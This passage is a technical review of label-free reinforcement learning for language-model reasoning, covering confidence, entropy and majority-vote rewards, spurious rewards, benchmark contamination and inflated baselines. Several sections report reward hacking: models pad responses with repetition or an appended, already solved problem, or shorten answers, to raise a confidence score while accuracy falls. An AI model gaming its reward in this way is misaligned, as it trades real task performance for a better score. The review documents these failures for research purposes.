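| Averaged negative entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$ | More concentrated token distributions on average | RENT |
| Summed negative entropy | $-\sum_t H_t$ | More concentrated distributions, and fewer tokens | EM-RL, token version |
| Sequence log-probability | $\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Likelier tokens, and fewer of them | EM-RL, sequence version |
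| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ | The same, but on a scale that exaggerates differences | RLSC |
| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ | Likelier tokens on average | Comparison experiments |
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, p_t)$ | Token distributions further from uniform | Intuitor |
| Top-two gap | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t \in \text{answer}} \big(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\big)$ | A wider lead of the likeliest token over the runner-up | RLSF |

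In the last row, $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities at position $t$, and $M$ is a scaling constant. The sum covers only the tokens of the final answer, so unlike the others, RLSF still needs a program to find that answer.

Self-certainty compares each token distribution with the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token a probability of $1/V$. Written out, the divergence at one position is

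$$D_{\text{KL}}(U \,\Vert\, p_t) = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_v \log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$$

Entropy weights each token by its probability, so the likely tokens dominate. Self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so the many unlikely tokens dominate. The two measures can therefore disagree, as in this example with a vocabulary of four tokens:

| | Distribution A | Distribution B |
|---|---|---|
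| Token probabilities | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.4995, 0.4995, 0.0005, 0.0005 |
| Entropy (lower is more confident) | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Top-two gap | 0.96 | 0 |
| Self-certainty | 2.08 | 2.76 |

Distribution A strongly favours one token, while B splits nearly all its probability evenly between two. Entropy and the top-two gap rank A as more confident, but self-certainty ranks B higher because two of B's tokens have almost no probability.

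### How length enters the score

Whether a formula sums or averages its terms matters as much as which measure it uses. Suppose the model gives two responses to the same question. The short one has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5. The long one has five, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8.

| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.35 | 0.32 |
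| Sequence log-probability | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| Average log-probability | −0.52 | −0.23 |

Sequence probability is higher for the short response, even though each of its tokens had a lower probability than almost any token in the long one. It is the product of the token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so adding a token can never raise it. Average log-probability is higher for the long response because it divides the total log-probability by the number of tokens.

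Averaging can also be exploited, because a model can raise the average by adding predictable tokens. If it appends ten tokens with a probability of 0.99 each to the long response, the average log-probability rises from −0.23 to −0.08, even if those tokens add nothing to the answer. The sequence probability falls slightly, from 0.32 to 0.29.

### RENT, EM-RL and Intuitor

Of the three methods, only RENT adapted models to the test questions themselves. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained separately on each benchmark without its answers, using GRPO with five rollouts per question. For GSM8K they trained on the standard training set instead. They also ran two controls: a reward for putting the answer in the required format, and a random reward of 0 or 1. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent, were:

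| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Correct format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
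| Averaged entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

RENT raised the average by 7.5 points, while each of the two controls raised it by 2.6, so about a third of RENT's gain may have little to do with confidence. RENT's lead over TTRL comes entirely from the 30 AIME problems, since the two methods are level on the other four benchmarks combined. The AIME result also looks unusual among the models tested. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RENT reached 8.2% on AIME, below the format reward's 8.6%.

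Agarwal and colleagues trained EM-RL on general mathematics and coding data, so their results measure ordinary training without labels. They subtracted a baseline computed from the other rollouts and added a KL penalty. On a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, EM-RL did about as well as GRPO and a similar algorithm, RLOO, both trained on 60,000 labelled examples. It beat both on AMC, Minerva's science and mathematics problems, and LeetCode programming tasks. A companion method, EM-INF, lowers entropy during generation without changing the weights.

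Zhao and colleagues also used a separate training set, the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset. With Qwen2.5-3B, they compared rewards based on self-certainty with rewards based on true answers and on majority votes. Two of their tests involve code. In LiveCodeBench the model writes programs, and in CRUXEval-O it predicts what a given program will output.

| Reward during training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
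|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| True answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

On mathematics, self-certainty did slightly worse than the other two rewards. Surprisingly, training with it only on mathematics improved performance on code. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the reward covers the whole response, not just the final answer, and so encourages the model to reason before it writes code.

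The evidence for this transfer has limitations. In some of the published examples, the model trained on true answers returned the blank code template or refused to answer, so part of the gap may reflect how well each model followed instructions. The gain on LiveCodeBench also depended on the KL penalty, without which the score fell to 8.1%, below the original model's. With Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained on self-certainty scored 19.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 20.0% for the one trained on true answers.

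Larger models needed different settings too. With the original settings, the seven-billion-parameter model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one, and training made this worse. Zhao and colleagues fixed it with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more rollouts per question.

### When a confident answer is wrong

All these rewards assume that a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident. This assumption can fail when a question has a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a car drives to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h, a model might confidently answer that the average speed is 45 km/h. The correct answer is 40 km/h, because the slow half of the trip takes twice as long as the fast half.

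Suppose the model writes the wrong solution in 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. The correct solution takes 30 tokens. Of these, 28 also have a probability of 0.95, but the two where the solution switches from speeds to travel times have a probability of only 0.3. The average log-probability is −0.05 for the wrong solution and −0.13 for the correct one. Sequence probability favours the wrong solution even more strongly, at 0.36 compared with 0.02 for the correct one.

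If five of eight rollouts give the correct answer, 40, and three give a wrong one, a majority vote picks 40. But if the wrong rollouts are slightly more confident, the confidence reward gives each of them an advantage of +1.29 and each correct one −0.77. The small gap in confidence has the same effect as a large one because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The confidence reward can therefore favor a minority answer over the majority answer, whether the minority is wrong, as it is here, or correct.

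He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial answer, whether it was right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Prabhudesai and colleagues examined how well a model's confidence in different parts of a response indicates correctness. Confidence in the last part of the response correlated with accuracy much better than confidence in the first part. Confidence in the tokens of the final answer alone was a poor guide, probably because once the model has derived an answer, it copies it into the answer box with near certainty, whether or not the derivation is sound. This is a problem for RLSF, which measures confidence only on those tokens.

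On some tasks, confidence may provide no useful signal. Agarwal and colleagues found that entropy minimization brought no improvement on questions about individual people's values. A model can assign high probability to the option most people would choose and still be poor at predicting what a particular person prefers.

Even a rise in accuracy does not prove the premise. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 accuracy from 36.0% to 63.4% by training it for 20 steps with only an entropy term that spreads out its token distributions. If lowering confidence can help this much, early gains from raising it may partly come from something both kinds of training share, such as better use of the answer format.

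Lowering entropy also brings quick gains, but they can reverse. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports meaningful improvements within ten training steps and a loss of reasoning ability when entropy falls too far. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* describes a similar experiment designed to rule out leaked test questions as the cause of the gains. The researchers pretrained a seven-billion-weight model from scratch on decontaminated data, and about ten steps on a single unlabelled example still improved it substantially.

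The meaning of a confidence score also changes as the weights change. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) recorded Qwen3-8B's scores during test-time training on AMC and found that the whole distribution drifted upwards until about step 100. A uniform drift doesn't affect GRPO, which compares rollouts only within a group, but it does affect a fixed cut-off, because a score that marked an unusually confident response at the start may be ordinary later.

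### Separating confidence from brevity

Summed rewards favour both confident and short responses, so a gain could come from either. Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) separated the two in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* by adding a reward that ignores confidence. This reward is $-T/T_{\max}$, where $T$ is the response length and $T_{\max}$ is the maximum length, so the shortest response always gets the highest reward. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on six other sets.

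| Reward | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.0 |
| Averaged negative entropy | 55.7 |
| Summed negative entropy | 60.7 |
| Length penalty alone | 63.1 |
| True answers | 62.6 |

The length penalty beat both entropy rewards and slightly outperformed rewards based on the true answers. The likely explanation is the limit of about 4,000 tokens per response, as Zhang, Cheng and Chu also suspect. Qwen3 models reason at length, and a response that hits the limit before reaching an answer scores zero. Before training, the 8-billion-weight model scored slightly below the 1.7-billion-weight model (41.0 against 42.7), as one would expect if the limit cut off many of its solutions. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit. The averaged entropy reward does not directly penalize length and still gained 14.7 points, so rewarding confidence may have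 a separate benefit.

The researchers also tested the opposite incentive with a reward that adds up the squared token probabilities, $\sum_t\sum_v p_t(v)^2$. Every token adds a positive amount, so longer responses earn a higher reward. Accuracy fell from the start for every model they trained with it.

All five of Zhang, Cheng and Chu's label-free rewards, including the length penalty, failed in this way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. RENT, however, raised the same model's MATH-500 score from 49.6% to 54.8%. RENT trained on the test questions with a KL penalty, while Zhang, Cheng and Chu trained on a much larger separate set without one. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

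### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

The formulas also help predict how each reward goes wrong in longer training. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four confidence rewards and a majority vote, tuning the settings for each separately. They averaged both entropy-based rewards over tokens, whereas the original EM-RL formulas sum over them, so their results for these rewards do not apply directly to EM-RL.

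**Sequence probability made responses too short.** If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about $7 \times 10^{-10}$. Halving its length multiplies the reward by about 38,000, far more than any plausible improvement in the reasoning could. The model grew more confident while its answers became too short to work through the problem. With the logarithm of this reward, Zhao and colleagues likewise saw response length and accuracy drop sharply on Qwen2.5-3B.

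**Rewards based on average entropy or average log-probability led to repetition.** Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict the next copy almost perfectly. Each repeated token then has an entropy and a log-probability near zero, which moves both averages towards their best possible values. Rollouts that fall into a loop therefore outscore the rest of their group, and the update makes loops more common. In an extreme case, Zhao and colleagues applied an entropy reward to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which already tended to repeat itself. After a few updates, the model produced the same character in response to every prompt.

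He and colleagues suggest that dividing by length would probably reduce the bias towards short responses. It would, but it could also create a bias towards long ones. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on average log-probability, its responses became too long and its accuracy fell.

**Self-certainty declined slowly.** Both it and majority voting kept accuracy higher than the other rewards did, and neither collapsed within one pass over the training data. He et al. attribute self-certainty's slow decline to its comparison with a uniform distribution, which makes the reward less aggressive than directly maximising probability. The formula supports this explanation because it weights every token in the vocabulary equally. With 100,000 tokens, the most likely one accounts for only one of 100,000 terms, so raising its probability from 0.5 to nearly 1 hardly changes the score by itself.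 The score rises mainly when the probabilities of unlikely tokens fall, which puts less direct pressure on the model to commit to a single continuation.

But self-certainty is still an average over tokens, so easy text can inflate it. Zhao and colleagues showed this by using a frozen copy of the original model to calculate the reward. After about 100 updates, the model in training learned to append a second, already solved problem to its answer. Its responses became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training remained stable in that experiment when the current model calculated the reward instead. Freezing the scorer, which helped SERPO, therefore does not always prevent reward hacking.

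## Reported gains by model size, model family and benchmark

Zuo and colleagues reported the first results for majority-vote rewards at test time, adapting each model to each benchmark separately. The table gives pass@1, in per cent, before and after TTRL for eight of these models. The first four are base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
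|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
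| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | not tested |

Accuracy rose in 28 of these 30 cases. One exception is Mistral-Nemo on AIME, where the model almost never generated a correct answer that voting could select.

Zuo and colleagues often express gains as percentages of the starting score, which makes small changes from a low base look large. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, improved by 117% on AIME, but that is a rise of 5.4 points, or fewer than two of the 30 problems. They also write that the smallest AIME gain among the six main models was 105%, but their table lists 73.6% for Qwen3-8B.

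The reported gain also depends on the scoring rule. Adaptation doubled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's AIME score when the researchers averaged over sampled answers, but the score stayed at 20.0% when they counted only the model's most likely response to each problem.

### Larger models

Zuo and colleagues conclude that TTRL's gains increase with model size, because larger models vote more accurately and so learn from better pseudo-labels. In Qwen2.5-Math, the average gain over the four benchmarks rose from 17.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 23.8 at 7 billion, although the smaller model gained more on MATH-500. In Qwen2.5, the average gain rose from 14.7 points at 7 billion parameters to 18.7 at 32 billion.

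The second pair is weaker evidence than its averages suggest. The two models finished almost level on AIME, at 23.3% and 24.0%. The larger one also started below the smaller one on AMC and MATH-500, which is odd for a model more than four times the size. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it started 1.4 points lower and finished 2.6 points higher, so it gained 4.0 points more, and about a third of that difference comes from its lower start.

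Longer training can favour smaller models. When He and colleagues trained models with majority-vote rewards on about 17,000 problems, the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model stayed stable much longer than the 4-billion-weight one. A Llama-based model with 3 billion weights stayed stable about 40 steps longer than its 8-billion-weight counterpart. The researchers suggest that larger models are more sensitive to noisy pseudo-labels. These runs were much longer than adaptation to a small test set, so the results qualify the claim about size but don't refute it.

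Qwen2.5-32B is the largest model in these experiments, and the later comparisons use models with at most seven billion parameters. None of the experiments tested TTRL on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### A comparison with a fixed training budget

In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues compared TTRL with RENT, which rewards low entropy, on five models and six benchmarks. They also tested their own method, PC-Dr.DPO. On each benchmark, they trained with every method for the same number of passes and scored the final model, even if an earlier checkpoint had done better. They used only instruction-tuned models so that learning the chat format would not count as progress.

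The researchers trained for longer than in the original experiments, with 240 passes over AIME instead of 80, 80 over AMC instead of 30, and 40 over MATH-500 instead of 10. TTRL took a vote among 32 rollouts and trained on eight of them, while RENT sampled eight rollouts. The last column of the table covers the 1,351 mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. A cross marks a run the researchers classed as collapsed.

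| Model | Reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | None | 2.9 | 0.8 | 22.0 | 50.7 | 24.1 | 39.5 |
| | TTRL | 3.3 | × | 33.6 | 62.3 | 23.5 | 10.9 |
| | RENT | 0.0 | × | 19.2 | 55.7 | × | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | None | 6.9 | 2.4 | 34.3 | 63.5 | 29.6 | 53.6 |
| | TTRL | 16.7 | 3.3 | 44.8 | 70.9 | 28.8 | 46.0 |
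| | RENT | × | × | × | 56.5 | 7.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 12.2 | 6.1 | 43.1 | 74.0 | 34.3 | 72.4 |
| | TTRL | 20.0 | 17.4 | 52.7 | 79.5 | 36.9 | 76.1 |
| | RENT | 10.0 | 16.7 | 47.6 | × | 33.5 | × |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | None | 11.1 | 8.0 | 46.8 | 73.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |
| | TTRL | 19.1 | 15.2 | 53.7 | 77.9 | 28.4 | 65.9 |
| | RENT | 15.8 | 11.5 | 48.6 | 64.8 | 25.0 | 60.8 |
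| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 7.4 | 0.3 | 18.5 | 40.3 | 26.4 | 43.5 |
| | TTRL | 13.3 | × | 29.9 | 57.4 | 27.9 | × |
| | RENT | × | × | × | × | 16.2 | 15.4 |

TTRL collapsed in three of its 30 runs and RENT in 11. Some runs not counted as collapsed also ended far below their starting point. For example, with TTRL, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on MMLU-Pro mathematics, about the score expected from random guessing among ten options. TTRL finished above the original model in 23 of 30 runs and RENT in only seven.

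RENT did much better in its original evaluation, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 16 points on AIME 2024 and about six on MATH-500. Here the same model's score fell slightly on AIME and collapsed on MATH-500. The fixed number of passes and use of the final checkpoint could explain much of the difference, but so could other settings.

For the three general-purpose Qwen2.5 models in this comparison, TTRL's gain on MATH-500 shrank from 11.6 points for the smallest to 7.4 for the middle one and 5.5 for the largest, partly because the larger models had less room to improve. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, the smallest model lost 28.6 points, the middle one lost 7.6 and the largest gained 3.7. On these figures, size helped mainly by limiting losses on benchmarks where the small models' votes were unreliable.

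AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Four of the five TTRL scores on it correspond to a whole number of problems solved, although each score is an average over 32 samples per problem. This would happen if nearly all the samples for each problem agreed by the end of training. In that case, a difference of 3.3 points between two scores may come from a single problem.

### Qwen and other model families

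In the original results, Qwen models generally gained much more than models from other families. On AMC, the five Qwen models gained between 11.3 and 32.5 points, while the seven other models that Zuo and colleagues tested, including four not in the first table, gained between 6.6 and 11.9.

But the comparison between families is confounded by training stage, because four of the five Qwen models were base models, while all seven non-Qwen models had already had some further training. The fifth Qwen model, Qwen3-8B, had also had further training, and its gain of 11.3 points was within the range of the non-Qwen models. Among the instruction-tuned models that Wang and colleagues tested, the four Qwen models gained between 6.9 and 11.6 points on AMC, and the Llama model gained 11.4. On MATH-500, the Llama model gained 17.1 points, more than any of the four Qwen models. Most of Qwen's apparent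 advantage therefore seems to come from adapting base models.

The families differ more in how often training fails. In the same comparison, Llama collapsed on two of six benchmarks with TTRL and on four with RENT. In the long runs by He and colleagues, every Llama variant eventually collapsed, the base model first, by step 40. The Qwen variants trained for mathematics or long reasoning remained stable.

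A third group (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the same models in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. This gives a rough idea of how well the results replicate.

| Model and benchmark | Zuo and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 6.0 → 13.3 | 7.4 → 13.3 | 4.7 → 13.3 |
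| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 19.4 → 31.3 | 18.5 → 29.9 | 20.6 → 31.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.9 → 61.6 | 40.3 → 57.4 | 43.9 → 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | not tested | 12.2 → 20.0 | 18.1 → 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | not tested | 6.1 → 17.4 | 6.4 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AMC | not tested | 43.1 → 52.7 | 43.6 → 52.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | not tested | 74.0 → 79.5 | 77.2 → 81.0 |

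The final scores are similar across studies, except for a spread of almost ten points for Llama on MATH-500. Two of Lin and colleagues' scores for the adapted Llama match the original paper's to the decimal, so they may not come from independent runs. The starting scores differ more. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended at 20.0% on AIME 2024 in both studies that tested it, but one reports a gain of 7.8 points and the other 1.9, either because the two groups measured the unadapted model differently or because of random variation in sampling.

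An average score can also rise while accuracy falls on many individual problems. Lin and colleagues tracked each problem through training and found that the models could reliably solve 44.5% of them from the start. The models went from failing to solving only 0.7% of problems, while their accuracy dropped on 21.6%.

### Low starting scores

Anything that lowers a model's score before adaptation inflates its reported gain. The clearest sign of this comes from an experiment by Zuo and colleagues, who split MATH-500 by difficulty and adapted Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to each level separately, with responses limited to 3,072 tokens.

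| Difficulty level | Accuracy (%) | Mean response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 → 71.2 | 2,339 → 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 → 76.2 | 2,125 → 614 |
| 3 | 36.3 → 76.3 | 2,121 → 672 |
| 4 | 32.5 → 58.7 | 1,775 → 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 → 39.2 | 1,751 → 985 |

Before adaptation, the model did worse on the easiest problems (level 1) than on those at levels 2 to 4, and it wrote its longest responses to them. The model probably often failed to stop, either reaching the length limit before it answered or continuing after it had answered. A lack of mathematical knowledge would not produce this pattern. Level 1 responses averaged 2,339 tokens. If the ones that stopped were already as short as responses became after training, about 70% must have hit the limit. Much of the 45-point gain at this level may therefore come from learning to stop.

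Because gains shrink as the problems get harder, the researchers instead infer from the same experiment that the model lacks the prior knowledge to learn from the hardest ones. Both explanations can be true, since a model that learns to stop will benefit most on problems it could already solve.

Lin and colleagues' experiments show a similar effect for Qwen3-4B. TTRL raised its average over four mathematics benchmarks from 19.3% to 57.6%, by far the largest gain among their three models. But Qwen3-4B started at 52.9% on MATH-500, well below the 77.2% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That score is also hard to reconcile with their statement that 74.4% of the model's problems were reliably solvable at the outset. A token limit may again have cut off many answers.

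The problem extends beyond TTRL. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely read papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, three of them about confidence rewards. In most, the score given for the untrained model was well below the figure in Qwen's own releases or in standardised evaluations. In several cases, the trained model did worse than a properly tested original. They list the likely causes:

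- prompts that ask for the answer in an unsuitable format
- programs that fail to extract a correct answer
- sampling temperatures other than the recommended one
- token limits that are too low
- a lack of worked examples in the prompt

A developer can correct each of these without changing a single weight.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model with the best-known TTRL result, is especially sensitive to its prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding meaningless placeholder text raised its performance by 19.4% without any training, more than any existing prompt did. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the official chat template, which marks the user's and model's turns, sharply reduced the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 base models on MATH-500. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to roughly the accuracy it had before training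 without the template, when it gave its single most likely response. The gains were marginal for the instruction-tuned version, which had already learned the template.

Comparing an adapted base model with the instruction-tuned version of the same model is a more demanding test. In the additional results of Zuo and colleagues, which score only the most likely response, TTRL brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 84.2% on MATH-500, while the instruction-tuned version scored 83.6% without adaptation. TTRL therefore roughly matched conventional training on this benchmark, but without labelled data. Its advantage was larger on harder problems. The adapted model scored 67.5% on AMC and 43.3% on AIME, compared with 53.0% and 16.7% for the instruction-tuned version.

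### Random and wrong rewards

Even a real improvement over a well-measured starting score may owe little to the content of the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some of them useless as a guide to correctness. Shao and colleagues report these gains on MATH-500:

| Reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| True answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
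| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Training this model with majority-vote rewards raised its score by 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than training it with random rewards. A study that compared TTRL only with the untrained model would attribute the whole gain to the majority vote. The original TTRL experiments also included comparisons with training on the true answers and with conventionally trained models, but they had no random-reward control.

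The best available control for test-time adaptation is the random reward that Prabhudesai and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It produced an average gain of 2.6 points, nearly half of the 5.7 points gained with the majority-vote reward. That share was larger on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Shao and colleagues trace the gains from random rewards to GRPO's clipping, which treats likely and unlikely tokens differently and, on balance, favours whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel out over many updates, because a coin-toss reward is as likely to give the token a positive advantage as a negative one. With a clipping range of $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.9 has an upper limit of $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$, which no probability can reach, and a lower limit of $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, so clipping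 stops only downward pushes. A token with a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.024 and 0.016, so clipping can stop pushes in both directions.

Qwen2.5-Math often works through a problem by writing code without running it. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90% with spurious rewards. Models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing from the same rewards.

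Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced the bias in a much simpler setting, a choice between two options with the same average reward. REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, correctly stayed neutral between them, but GRPO drifted towards whichever option the model had favoured at the start.

Clipping may not be the whole explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the prompt matters too. Researchers gave a partly trained OLMo 2 model strings of random tokens in place of questions and rewarded its responses at random. After 500 steps, the outcome differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that the instruction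 elicits useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. If so, the effect is not limited to Qwen.

### Benchmark questions in the training data

Another possible explanation for the gains from random rewards is that Qwen models had already seen the benchmarks. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they could reproduce the rest word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems they completed exactly.

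| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. This is hard to explain unless the problems were in its training data. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, the figure fell to 2.0%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* notes that the Qwen2.5-Math technical report acknowledges possible contamination because the training and test sets of MATH are so similar.

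Wu and colleagues tested whether random rewards still work on unseen problems. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions of any length and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions with three kinds of reward. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Inverted rewards, which give 1 to wrong answers and 0 to right ones, quickly made the model worse. Training changed the model's responses less on MATH-500 than on the new arithmetic, as one would expect if it had mainly helped the model recall what it had memorised.

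They conclude that spurious rewards work on Qwen because of contamination, not strong mathematical ability. The experiment does not fully separate these two explanations. MATH-500 problems require choosing a method, such as writing code, whereas the generated problems require long, exact calculations with decimals. Random rewards may have failed on the generated problems because the model had no better method for them to elicit.

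*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, regards the question as open. It considers clipping, contamination and model strength as possible explanations. Proponents of the third argue that the clipping bias is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. The studies' results are hard to compare directly because their prompts, clipping and models differ. The review does find agreement on one point, that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful.

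Contamination can inflate the gains from TTRL. If a model has memorised an answer but produces it in only some rollouts, that answer can still win the vote, and training then makes the model produce it consistently. This raises the score on that benchmark, but the score on a new set of problems would rise much less. MATH-500 and AMC, which show many of the largest gains in the first table, are also the benchmarks that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce best.

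### Choosing the best checkpoint

Measured accuracy fluctuates during training, so reporting the highest score inflates the result even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model's true accuracy on AIME stays constant and its measured score varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is plausible for 30 problems with 16 samples each. The best of 20 independent measurements will be about 2.8 points too high on average. With four samples per problem, as in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, the error would be about twice as large.

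Choosing the best checkpoint also hides late failures. A run that gains ten points and then collapses looks like a success, although someone without the correct answers would not have known when to stop it. Wang and colleagues therefore report only the final checkpoint.

Zuo and colleagues propose selecting a checkpoint with measures that need no answer key, such as entropy and the share of rollouts that agree with the majority. These measures can be misleading. When Wang and colleagues adapted Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to AIME 2025, agreement rose to almost 100% while accuracy fell to zero, so choosing the checkpoint with the most agreement would have selected one of the least accurate.

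### Gains that remain

Several TTRL results, including some on Llama models, are difficult to explain by these effects alone. Wu and colleagues found that random and wrong rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 and eventually made it worse, and that the base version could reproduce almost none of the problems. TTRL raised the instruction-tuned model's score on the same benchmark from 48.6% to 63.7%. The content of the reward evidently mattered here, although some of the gain could still come from better formatting or shorter responses.

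Models that already reason well provide another test because they have less to learn about answer formats. Zuo and colleagues gave these models a limit of 32,768 tokens, which makes truncated answers less likely. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024, a gain of about five problems. Qwen3-8B, with long reasoning switched on, and one other reasoning model each gained about ten points. The evidence is limited because they drew only four responses per problem, and AIME 2024 may have been in the training data of all three models.

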